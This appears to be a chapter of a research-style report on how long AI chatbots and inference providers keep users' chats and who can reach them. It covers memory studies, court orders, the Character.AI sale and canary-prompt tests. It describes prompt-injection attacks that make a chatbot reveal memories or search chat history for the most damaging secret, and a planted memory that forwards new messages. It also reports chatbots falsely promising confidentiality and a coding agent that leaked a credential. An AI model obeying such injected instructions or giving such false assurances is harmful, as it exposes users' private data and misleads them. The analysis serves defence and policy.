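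Some of ChatGPT's controls seem to delete data but leave it stored. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the source. Archiving a chat removes it from the sidebar but keeps it in the account, along with anything ChatGPT copied into it from a connected mailbox, as OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains. Files in the Library also remain after the user deletes the chat where they uploaded them.

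Google tells users that deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers. But if a user deletes an email from a connected Gmail account, Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion. Anthropic's retention terms are unclear on whether deleting a chat also removes what Claude has remembered from it, so users should check Claude's saved memories separately.

According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users choose at the start of a temporary chat whether to personalise it, and a personalised one can read all their existing memories. A hostile page opened there could include instructions to reveal those memories, just as it could in an ordinary chat. Users might not realise this and might open unfamiliar websites in a temporary chat because they expect it to be safe.

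An unpersonalised temporary chat is much safer because it has no access to memories, custom instructions or plugins. Neither version creates memories, which should also stop a page from planting one. If Marta had compared removal firms in an unpersonalised chat, the attacker's page could have taken little beyond her question.

### What ChatGPT has saved about its users

Two research groups have examined saved memories in chat records donated by volunteers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories belonging to 65 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. To check whether the user had asked for each memory, they searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" and "save". They found such a request for only 84 memories (4%). ChatGPT had apparently saved the other 96% without being asked.

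The paper's listed search terms are all English, and over half the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the researchers may have missed some requests. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in a larger study called *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, also searched in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for typing errors, and got nearly the same result. They examined 7,051 memories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that users had requested 4.64% of them.

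Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the memories they studied as personal data under European law. Another 7% fell into a category for especially sensitive subjects, such as health, religion and ethnic origin, but 54% of participants had at least one memory of this kind, and 35% had one about their health. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

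These percentages are rough. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100.

About half the memories also recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded that the user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A note about loneliness would be useful to a fraudster, even though European law does not necessarily class it as specially sensitive.

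An attacker could also trust most of the memories they stole. A model used as a judge classified 77% of the memories as restating or paraphrasing what the user had told ChatGPT, and 9% as having little or no support in the user's messages. Some of the mistakes were small, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana.

Zaman and Hoque also analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people. About 21% contained health information. The researchers judged the privacy risk to be high or extreme in 3.6%, for example because the user had named a hospital or disclosed an addiction.

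They argue that ChatGPT's memory makes this risk worse by condensing passing remarks into a lasting medical profile. Their striking examples include a memory (with identifying details altered) of a 52-year-old farmer in treatment for severe depression. But their totals don't show that memory selects for risky material. The share of memories at high or extreme risk was also 3.6%, and symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller part of the health information in memories than in chats. Most of the "health" memories recorded only something like an age or an occupation.

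Condensing the material still helps an attacker. The stored memory about the farmer fits in one sentence, whereas the attacker might otherwise have had to piece the facts together from several long conversations.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone has five chats a day with a chatbot that can search all of them, and 4% of them contain something sensitive. These numbers are illustrative, but 4% is close to the share of chats that Zaman and Hoque rated high risk for health alone.

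If the provider automatically deletes chats after 30 days, the model can reach 150 chats at any time, of which 6 are sensitive. Without automatic deletion, it can reach 5,475 chats after three years, of which 219 are sensitive.

Suppose the chatbot reads 500 hostile pages, each with a 0.1% chance of stealing data. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. This chance is the same for both users, because the number of old chats doesn't affect whether the model follows a hostile page's instructions. Retention changes only how much data a successful attack can take.

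A provider may keep a back-end copy of a chat for 30 days after the user deletes it. Cutting that period to one day would help users in other ways, but an attacker could still reach the same 6 or 219 sensitive chats, because the attack doesn't reach back-end copies.

The 39% figure depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If all 500 pages used the same trick, and it either always worked on this chatbot or never did, the chance of a theft would be 0.1%. The figure for a real user could lie anywhere between the two, or outside them if the pages succeeded more or less often than assumed. The comparison between 6 and 219 does not depend on that assumption.

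Five chats a day is also a lot. The median participant in Zaman and Hoque's study had 75 chats in total, or about three high-risk chats if 3.6% are high-risk. Automatic deletion after 30 days would protect very little for someone like that. A quarter of the participants had more than 208 chats, so an attack could expose more of their data.

### Does retention raise the stakes?

Longer retention may not add much to the loss, because an attacker rarely gets everything. Paul's links carried only three facts out of Claude, and he could have found three in a month of chats just as well as in three years of them. If an attacker can extract only a little data, most of the 219 sensitive chats are safe.

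But an attacker with room for only one secret can have the model look for the best one. Suppose that one sensitive chat in a hundred contains something that could ruin the user, such as evidence of a crime or an affair. The chance that at least one of n sensitive chats does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which gives these results for the same user:

| Age at which chats are deleted | Sensitive chats within reach | Chance that a ruinous one is among them |
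|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 6% |
| 3 months | 18 | 17% |
| 18 months | 110 | 67% |
| 3 years | 219 | 89% |

A longer history therefore helps the attacker even if he can steal only a sentence. If a theft has a 39% chance of happening and the model always finds the worst secret, the user's overall risk of losing a ruinous secret is about 2% if the provider deletes chats after 30 days and 35% if it deletes them after three years. The attacker depends on chat-history search for this, because without it he could take only what happened to be in the prompt.

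A long history also contains more chance remarks from which the model can infer facts, as Claude inferred Paul's home town.

Some channels can carry a lot of data. The upload that Rehberger used against Claude could hold 30 megabytes. At five chats a day and 5 kilobytes of text per chat, three years of chats come to about 27 megabytes and would fit in a single file. The model would first have to retrieve them all, which would take many searches and might well fail.

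Most of the thefts so far were small. Researchers took an email's subject line in SearchLeak and a name and address in ShadowLeak. They needed only enough data to demonstrate the flaws, so the size of these thefts is a poor guide to how much a criminal would take.

The objection about mailboxes is harder to answer. Someone who has connected a Gmail account with fifteen years of messages may have bank letters, test results and password resets in it, and an attacker could still reach all of them after she deleted her old chats. Disconnecting the mailbox would protect her far more than any change in how long the provider keeps chats. The two stores hold different things, since people ask a chatbot about symptoms they would never describe in an email. But ChatGPT can also copy her mail into its chats, so the stores overlap.

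Deleting chats offers little protection against a planted memory like SpAIware's, which copies new messages to the attacker as the user writes them. If the memory stayed in place for three years, the attacker would receive all 219 sensitive chats even if the provider deleted each one after 30 days.

Retention increases the potential loss most for someone who uses the chatbot every day, leaves search on and has no large mailbox connected. It makes little difference for an occasional user.

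Users can also put old chats out of the chatbot's reach without deleting them. Where ChatGPT offers the "Reference chat history" setting, a user can turn it off and still read her old conversations. OpenAI also offers project-only memory, which lets chats in a project refer to each other but not to anything outside it, and prevents outside chats from referring to them. If Marta kept her house move in such a project, instructions hidden in a hostile removal firm's page should be able to reach her budget and moving dates but not last year's question about her medicine. Her saved files and connected accounts would need separate limits.

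### Why providers keep old chats

Convenience is the reason providers give most prominently. OpenAI says memory saves people from repeating themselves in each new chat. In its example, a user asks what flash equipment to buy for underwater photography. ChatGPT uses stored details about the user's camera and lights to recommend a part that fits, rather than the general shopping list it would give without memory.

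Providers also keep data to maintain safety, investigate abuse, fix faults and meet legal obligations. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read chats for such reasons, and to improve its models if the user hasn't opted out. Developers have a strong motive to keep chats for training because they need ever more text, and King and colleagues argue that companies describe this use too favorably. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues see as a way to make people feel guilty about turning it off. Microsoft told users that more varied conversations would help Copilot understand their languages and regions.

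Of these purposes, only convenience requires the chatbot to read old chats while it answers. Investigators can search a log that the model can't access, and engineers can train on a separate copy. A provider could therefore meet its safety and legal needs without exposing any more data to prompt injection.

A chatbot doesn't always need complete conversations to be convenient. To recommend the right camera flash, ChatGPT needs only a line or two about the user's camera. OpenAI did find that short saved notes went out of date and left out too much, which is some evidence that fuller records help. But its new system uses old chats to keep a summary current. In principle, the software could do that in the background without letting the model search the original chats during a conversation that contains a stranger's web page.

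### Data minimisation and storage limitation

Under Article 5 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). King and colleagues note that California's privacy law also contains a version of data minimisation.

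Neither principle sets a number of days. A provider can argue that it needs to keep a chat for as long as the user might want to reread it, and many users would agree. Storage limitation therefore probably doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to delete ChatGPT or Claude conversations after 30 days. It is a stronger argument for deleting copies that serve only the provider, but injection can't reach those copies.

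Data minimisation may be more useful against theft, because it also governs how a company uses the data it keeps. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to limit, by default, how much personal data they process, how long they store it and how accessible it is. A regulator could reasonably ask why a model needs access to three years of a user's medical questions to answer one about restaurants. Limiting the search to relevant subjects would reduce the data an attacker could reach without deleting any chats, provided that the software set the limit before the model read any outside text.

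Providers also need a legal basis under the GDPR for processing the data. In the Stanford review, every developer that mentioned the GDPR relied on "legitimate interests", which a company has to weigh against people's rights. According to its notice, Google uses that basis for improving its models but relies on consent for Gemini's memory, so users can withdraw their permission. Article 9 generally requires more, such as explicit consent, for health data and other especially sensitive information. Someone who mentions her illness in a chat and leaves a default setting alone probably has not given explicit consent to a memory about it.

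The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, but it does cover data that could still be used to identify someone. Removing the name from a chat may not make it anonymous. The farmer's memory contained no name, yet his neighbours could probably have recognised him from his age, work and treatment. King and colleagues doubt that companies can fully anonymise chats, and recommend that they filter out personal information by default, including from uploaded files.

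Dash and colleagues tried to reduce the data before the chatbot receives it. They trained models to predict what ChatGPT might remember from a message and to suggest a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. They report that more than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user, while keeping the meaning of the request.

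Rewriting a question to leave out personal details works best for general questions. A woman who wants to know whether her blood test is worrying has to give the result, and probably her age. Rewritten questions also remain in the chat history, and a model given a dozen questions about quitting cannabis could infer that the user is trying to quit.

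## Stored chats claimed by a court and by a buyer

A provider can keep to its own retention periods only until someone with more authority overrides them. Stored chats were at issue in two cases that did not involve prompt injection. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that ChatGPT users had deleted. In October 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt and put its business up for sale, including users' conversations.

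### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. During the suit, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. This included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

The order covered most ordinary users but not every business customer, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025):

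| Product | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted data? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| OpenAI's service for developers (the API) | Yes, unless the customer had zero data retention |
| The API with zero data retention | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store prompts or answers. The order did not affect customers with this arrangement because OpenAI had none of their data to keep. OpenAI does store Enterprise chats, but the judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them. The order did cover Team chats, so a small firm could pay for a business plan and still have its deleted chats preserved.

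Each side in an American lawsuit has to keep evidence that may be relevant, even if it would ordinarily discard it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the publishers wanted to examine how people use ChatGPT to produce text that the publishers say infringes their copyrights. A chat that reproduces a newspaper article is evidence of this, and nobody can recover it once OpenAI has erased it. Deleted chats may also differ from the ones people keep, since someone who had used ChatGPT to read an article without paying might have more reason than most to delete the chat.

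OpenAI called the demand an overreach based on speculation that the chats might contain something useful. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, wrote that keeping everything conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to users. OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge.

The publishers had good reason to want some deleted chats preserved, but OpenAI was probably right that the order was too broad. A random sample would have been enough to answer many of the publishers' questions, since something that happens once in a million chats should turn up about 20 times in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI could have kept a sample of deleted chats and erased the rest on schedule, although the publishers would then have lost any especially damaging example outside the sample.

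### What OpenAI still holds

OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system under a legal hold, so it could use them only to meet legal obligations. It said that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that the order did not change which chats it used for training.

Suppose Marta lived in the United States and deleted a chat about her medicine in June 2025. The chat disappeared from her account, but OpenAI's lawyers still had a copy. Data under a legal hold is kept as a back-end copy, which prompt injection is not known to reach.

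OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The publishers still wanted a specific set of data from April to September, and OpenAI said in October that it was storing this data in the same restricted way. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The stored data probably starts in April, before the order, because of the 30-day deletion period. Chats that users deleted in the second half of April would still have been in OpenAI's systems in mid-May, so some chats were kept even though users had deleted them before the order existed.

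OpenAI said it would not turn this data over to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time", and it gave no date for erasing the data.

### Twenty million conversations for the publishers

The publishers also wanted to read some of ChatGPT's logs, which led to a separate order. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI then asked to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

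On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in early December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not shown how the logs would endanger users' privacy.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even chats unrelated to newspapers could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts applying that rule consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. If OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes other than reading the news, the publishers need to see what those purposes are.

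Wang relied on three safeguards for users: the smaller number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order governing how the parties may use the material. The smaller number gives the average user a lot of protection. OpenAI had tens of billions of logs, so the sample contains at most about one in a thousand. If OpenAI drew it at random, someone with 1,000 conversations should expect no more than about one to be included.

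Removing identifying details protects a person whose chat is in the sample less, since what remains may still identify them, as with the farmer's memory. The protective order matters more for these users because it restricts the people who read the chats.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected OpenAI's argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy. He found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). This is a lenient test, because Stein had to decide whether Wang had made a clear mistake, not whether he would have struck the same balance.

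The suit was still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, an American writers' group. It is unclear whether OpenAI has handed over all the logs.

The sample was probably separate from the deleted chats under the legal hold, since OpenAI had said in October that it was not turning those over. Either order could have covered a user's chats even if the other did not.

### A bankrupt company's promise not to sell

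Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, some of which users have set up as therapists or doctors. It had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it announced that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

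Those assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). They also included users' IP addresses, location data, and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some people had told the "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

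American bankruptcy law restricts a company's sale of customers' personal information if its privacy policy promised not to transfer it. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, quotes Character.AI's policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company argued that the policy still permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous".

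Users who asked the chatbot itself got a much firmer answer. In its filing, the Justice Department's office quoted a character's reply that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without the user's permission. The model had no control over what the company did with its records. ChatGPT had given a similarly false assurance in Check Point's lab-results demonstration.

The office wanted the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on which data a company may sell and on what terms. On 30 October the judge only encouraged Character.AI to consider one. By 18 November the court had agreed to appoint one, as Oregon's attorney general announced in a press release (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). The ombudsman must report before any sale goes through, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

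### The first bid and the states' objection

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for its app and user data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret on commercial grounds. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved the bidder only on condition that the backer be named, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

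*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that the two companies signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI made several promises in it about users' consent and privacy, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules after that.

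A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that state law bars selling users' personal information, especially chats that people wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. They also asked the court to reject the bidder and deny it a $350,000 fee if it lost the auction, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). If the sale went ahead, they wanted the court to at least remove children's conversations and other sensitive information.

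One of their complaints is that the buyer would have no obligation to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. Some state privacy laws might still give users a right to deletion, but the contract does not, so a user's protection would depend on where she lives.

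### The auction and the minors' accounts

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, more than three times its opening offer. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

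In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said that the new owner would run the platform, and that the chats would move so that people could keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data, and that Smirks and Pangs was committed to maintaining high standards of safety and privacy.

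The company's argument about continuity has merit, since many users presumably want to keep conversations they have spent hundreds of hours on, and a buyer can't offer them that without the records. But a buyer that runs the app can also sell the data or train models on it unless prohibited, and the contract signed in November contained no such prohibition. The final terms may be stricter, and the court can add conditions.

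Excluding minors' accounts meets much of the states' main concern, but perhaps not all of it. The states objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, while the company's statement refers to the accounts of "under-18 users". That may not include someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18. There could be many such people. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations in 2025, so most of what minors wrote in them should be at least a year old. The company may also treat the accounts of children who gave a false age at sign-up as adult accounts.

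As of 5 December 2026, the court had not decided whether to approve the sale. It had moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

### Who can break a promise to delete

Whether a provider keeps its promise to delete chats also depends on others. OpenAI wanted to keep erasing deleted chats, but a court stopped it at the request of companies that most ChatGPT users had no dealings with. Character.AI's users may have their deletion requests answered in January by a company other than the one whose policy they accepted.

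Users can reduce this risk by deleting chats early. The preservation order did not affect chats that OpenAI had already erased by May 2025. Character.AI's users can ask for deletion before the sale closes, but the company faces lawsuits and government investigations and may have to keep some chats as evidence.

The Character.AI chats are being transferred as part of a working product and will stay in users' accounts, unlike the chats in OpenAI's legal hold. If the new owner let its characters search old conversations and read web pages, an attacker could put a prompt injection on a web page to try to extract those chats.

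## Two million planted secrets: testing promises not to keep prompts

The order against OpenAI and the sale of Character.AI were public, but customers can't inspect a company's servers to check whether it keeps prompts it promised not to store. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested such promises from the outside and published the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

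### How many companies see one prompt

Most of the findings concern companies that sell developers access to AI models. Developers of small apps rarely run models themselves. They can pay an inference provider, which runs models on its own servers, or a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many providers. On an inference marketplace, sellers compete for requests on price. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post about the experiment, quotes Moore's warning that "every hop can see the entire prompt and response".

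Suppose Marta plans her move with an app that works this way. The app adds her saved memories and any emails it has retrieved to her prompt, so every company on the route receives her note about her medicine. If she deletes the note, the app can't send it again, but any company that kept an earlier prompt still has it.

### A key that only one prompt contained

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts, each with its own web links and login details. The bait included keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, these keys worked but opened empty accounts that logged every use. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could trace any use of it to that prompt and look up the model, router and privacy setting involved.

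The team also traced where requests went. Each request included the URL of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its IP address. Error messages from slightly faulty requests showed which companies had forwarded those requests. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

### Thieves, sellers and a scraper

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. The largest was in late October, when an attacker took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods, including a couple of hundred AWS keys.

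The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and attempted to create new users to keep access. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, since secrets from both turned up on the same rented server.

Researchers staged all the prompt-injection thefts described earlier, but these thieves were real and probably have real victims. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the providers handled the bait alongside ordinary customers' requests, and that Dragos considers it almost certain the attackers copied those requests too.

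Sellers on the marketplace offered models at the lowest price, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. They appeared to be individuals using home internet connections. One seller in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. Customers could reach these sellers without choosing the marketplace because one router had been forwarding some of its traffic there without disclosure. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

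The third finding concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They opened links from roughly two in three of the requests that Dragos had marked as not to be collected or retained. The same scraper appeared when Dragos used American companies that host the lab's models.

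In one case, somebody posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had shown the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

### How the companies replied

On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model) from its zero-data-retention list. Some of the 125 were removed as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company notified customers who might be affected, said the tests showed no breach of its own systems, and began adapting Moore's method to continue testing. A withdrawn endpoint must now pass a check before it returns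 to the list.

OpenRouter has not named the three providers, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three where Dragos found thefts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, takes their names from a social media post and estimates that they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenRouter handles about 25 trillion tokens a day, so that share could be up to 125 billion tokens a day.

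Several companies published their own explanations or advice:

| Company | Its account |
|---|---|
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab | A security monitor extracted links from forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. MiniMax has switched it off on the routes it has confirmed. |
| StreamLake | A configuration error may have let third parties read or keep requests sent to two MiniMax endpoints before 22 October. |
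| Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models | Customers should treat any secret they sent to three of those models as exposed. |
| Together AI | An outsider used a leaked credential to download stored samples of customers' prompts. |

MiniMax says it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax may or may not be the lab Dragos describes. If it is, an automatic security monitor could explain the scraper but not the link someone posted on Feishu weeks later.

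### What a used key proves

The use of a planted AWS key is strong evidence that someone read the prompt, because nobody could have guessed the key. But it doesn't always show which company gave them access. One of the planted keys had gone through the router that was secretly forwarding traffic, so the seller who used it was not a company the customer had chosen. Dragos could determine this only through its route tracing.

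An opened link is weaker evidence, because software may open it to check for malware and then discard the prompt. A visit after 24 days shows that someone stored something, but a visit within seconds does not.

The thefts of prompts marked for zero data retention don't show that the two providers broke their promises, because an attacker inside a provider's systems can copy every prompt as it arrives, even if the provider deletes it immediately. That seems to have happened in the October breach. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, and Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic at the point of entry.

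If nobody uses a planted secret, that does not prove that the provider kept its promise. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of trying the key in any given stolen prompt. If he copies 200 of Dragos's prompts, the chance that he gives himself away is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If he copies 20, it is 18%. The test would also miss a thief who collects medical secrets and has no interest in cloud accounts, and a provider that broke its promise by training a model on the prompts.

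For the same reason, the results do not give a rate of leakage. A couple of hundred stolen keys among two million prompts is about 0.01%, but the rate at one provider was 100% during those periods in October. A customer needs to know the rate at her own provider, and the published accounts don't give the number of prompts each provider received.

The findings about marketplaces and resellers also don't carry over to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose users send their questions directly to the company that runs the model rather than to whichever seller is cheapest. Moore considers this the least exposed option short of running a model on one's own hardware. But Dragos found one large American provider still opening a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The provider had evidently kept the link, though not necessarily the rest of the prompt.

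### Titles and prompts sent to trackers

Outside scripts on a consumer chatbot's web page can also create further copies of what the user types. Companies add these scripts to measure visits and advertising. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined what such trackers received in May 2026 from 42 chatbot sites, of which 25 were general and 17 specialised in health, law or education.

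The researchers used each site by hand in a browser that recorded all outgoing traffic. On the general chatbots, they typically created an account, asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist there, and switched between the two chats. On the specialised sites, they asked more sensitive questions, for instance about anxiety or immigration status. They kept the default settings and accepted any cookie notice. Then they searched the traffic for their exact questions and the titles the chatbots gave the conversations, excluding traffic to the chatbot company itself and to services such as payment processors.

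They found that 21 of the chatbots sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompt. (Both totals appear to count iAsk, an education site, twice because the researchers also tested its companion mode, which would leave 20 and eight separate services.) You.com sent the exact prompt most often, in an average of 92 requests to Google each time the user asked something.

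To see how this happened, Bekos and colleagues repeated parts of the test in a version of Chromium that logs everything a page's scripts do. Trackers routinely read the title of the page they are on, which on a news site is a headline. A chatbot page often takes its title from the conversation, so the same script collects a summary of what the user asked. The researchers regard much of this leakage as inadvertent, which is plausible.

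A title can reveal a lot if the recipient knows whose it is. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in eight cases the same company received both. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent the title and the address in a single request to Meta and ByteDance.

ChatGPT was among the 13. Its page sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, while Grok's page sent titles to Google but no email addresses. Both sites had removed these trackers by the second part of the study. Claude's page was allowed to contact 56 outside domains, but the study does not list Claude among the chatbots that leaked titles or prompts.

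That is only limited reassurance, because the researchers ran one session for each type of account and did not test phone apps. They also searched for complete titles and prompts, so they would have missed fragments or encrypted text. Their figures could also be too high for users who refuse cookies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of 20 chatbots, found a more serious leak at three of them, which shared parts of the conversation, including the chatbot's answers, with Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what a visitor did on the page.

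### Copies that the user cannot delete

An attacker can get these copies without prompt injection by breaking into the company that holds them. The company itself can also be the attacker, as with the marketplace sellers.

Shorter retention helps against some of these thefts. Together AI had collected prompts in June and July for testing and stored them in a private repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then mistakenly published a credential for that repository. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five planted secrets, and tested secrets found in them. If Together had deleted the samples before the credential leaked, the outsider could not have downloaded them. Deletion would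 not have helped in the October breach, where the attacker apparently copied live requests.

Marta's risk depends on how many companies hold a copy, as well as on time. If each company has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, her risk is 2% with one company and 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, with five, assuming the breaches are independent. They may not be, since one attacker seems to have compromised two of Dragos's providers, but each extra copy can only add to the risk.

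Marta may never learn which companies these are. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a November 2026 breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking app. Deleting a chat in an app like Notion affects the app's copy. Whether a provider behind the app deletes its own copy depends on a contract the user hasn't seen. A tracker's copy is subject to the advertising company's rules, and the chatbot's delete button is unlikely to remove it.

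Some providers are trying to replace the promise not to keep prompts with something customers can check. In private inference, the customer's software sends the encrypted prompt to a protected machine, whose hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it is running. The software can inspect the certificate before it sends anything. Miller notes that OpenAI is testing the idea.

It is not yet a complete answer. A certificate can show that a machine is running the expected code, but that code may still have a flaw that lets somebody in. NEAR AI sells this kind of service, and on 8 November an intruder got into one of its servers through a flaw in the software that runs its models. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.
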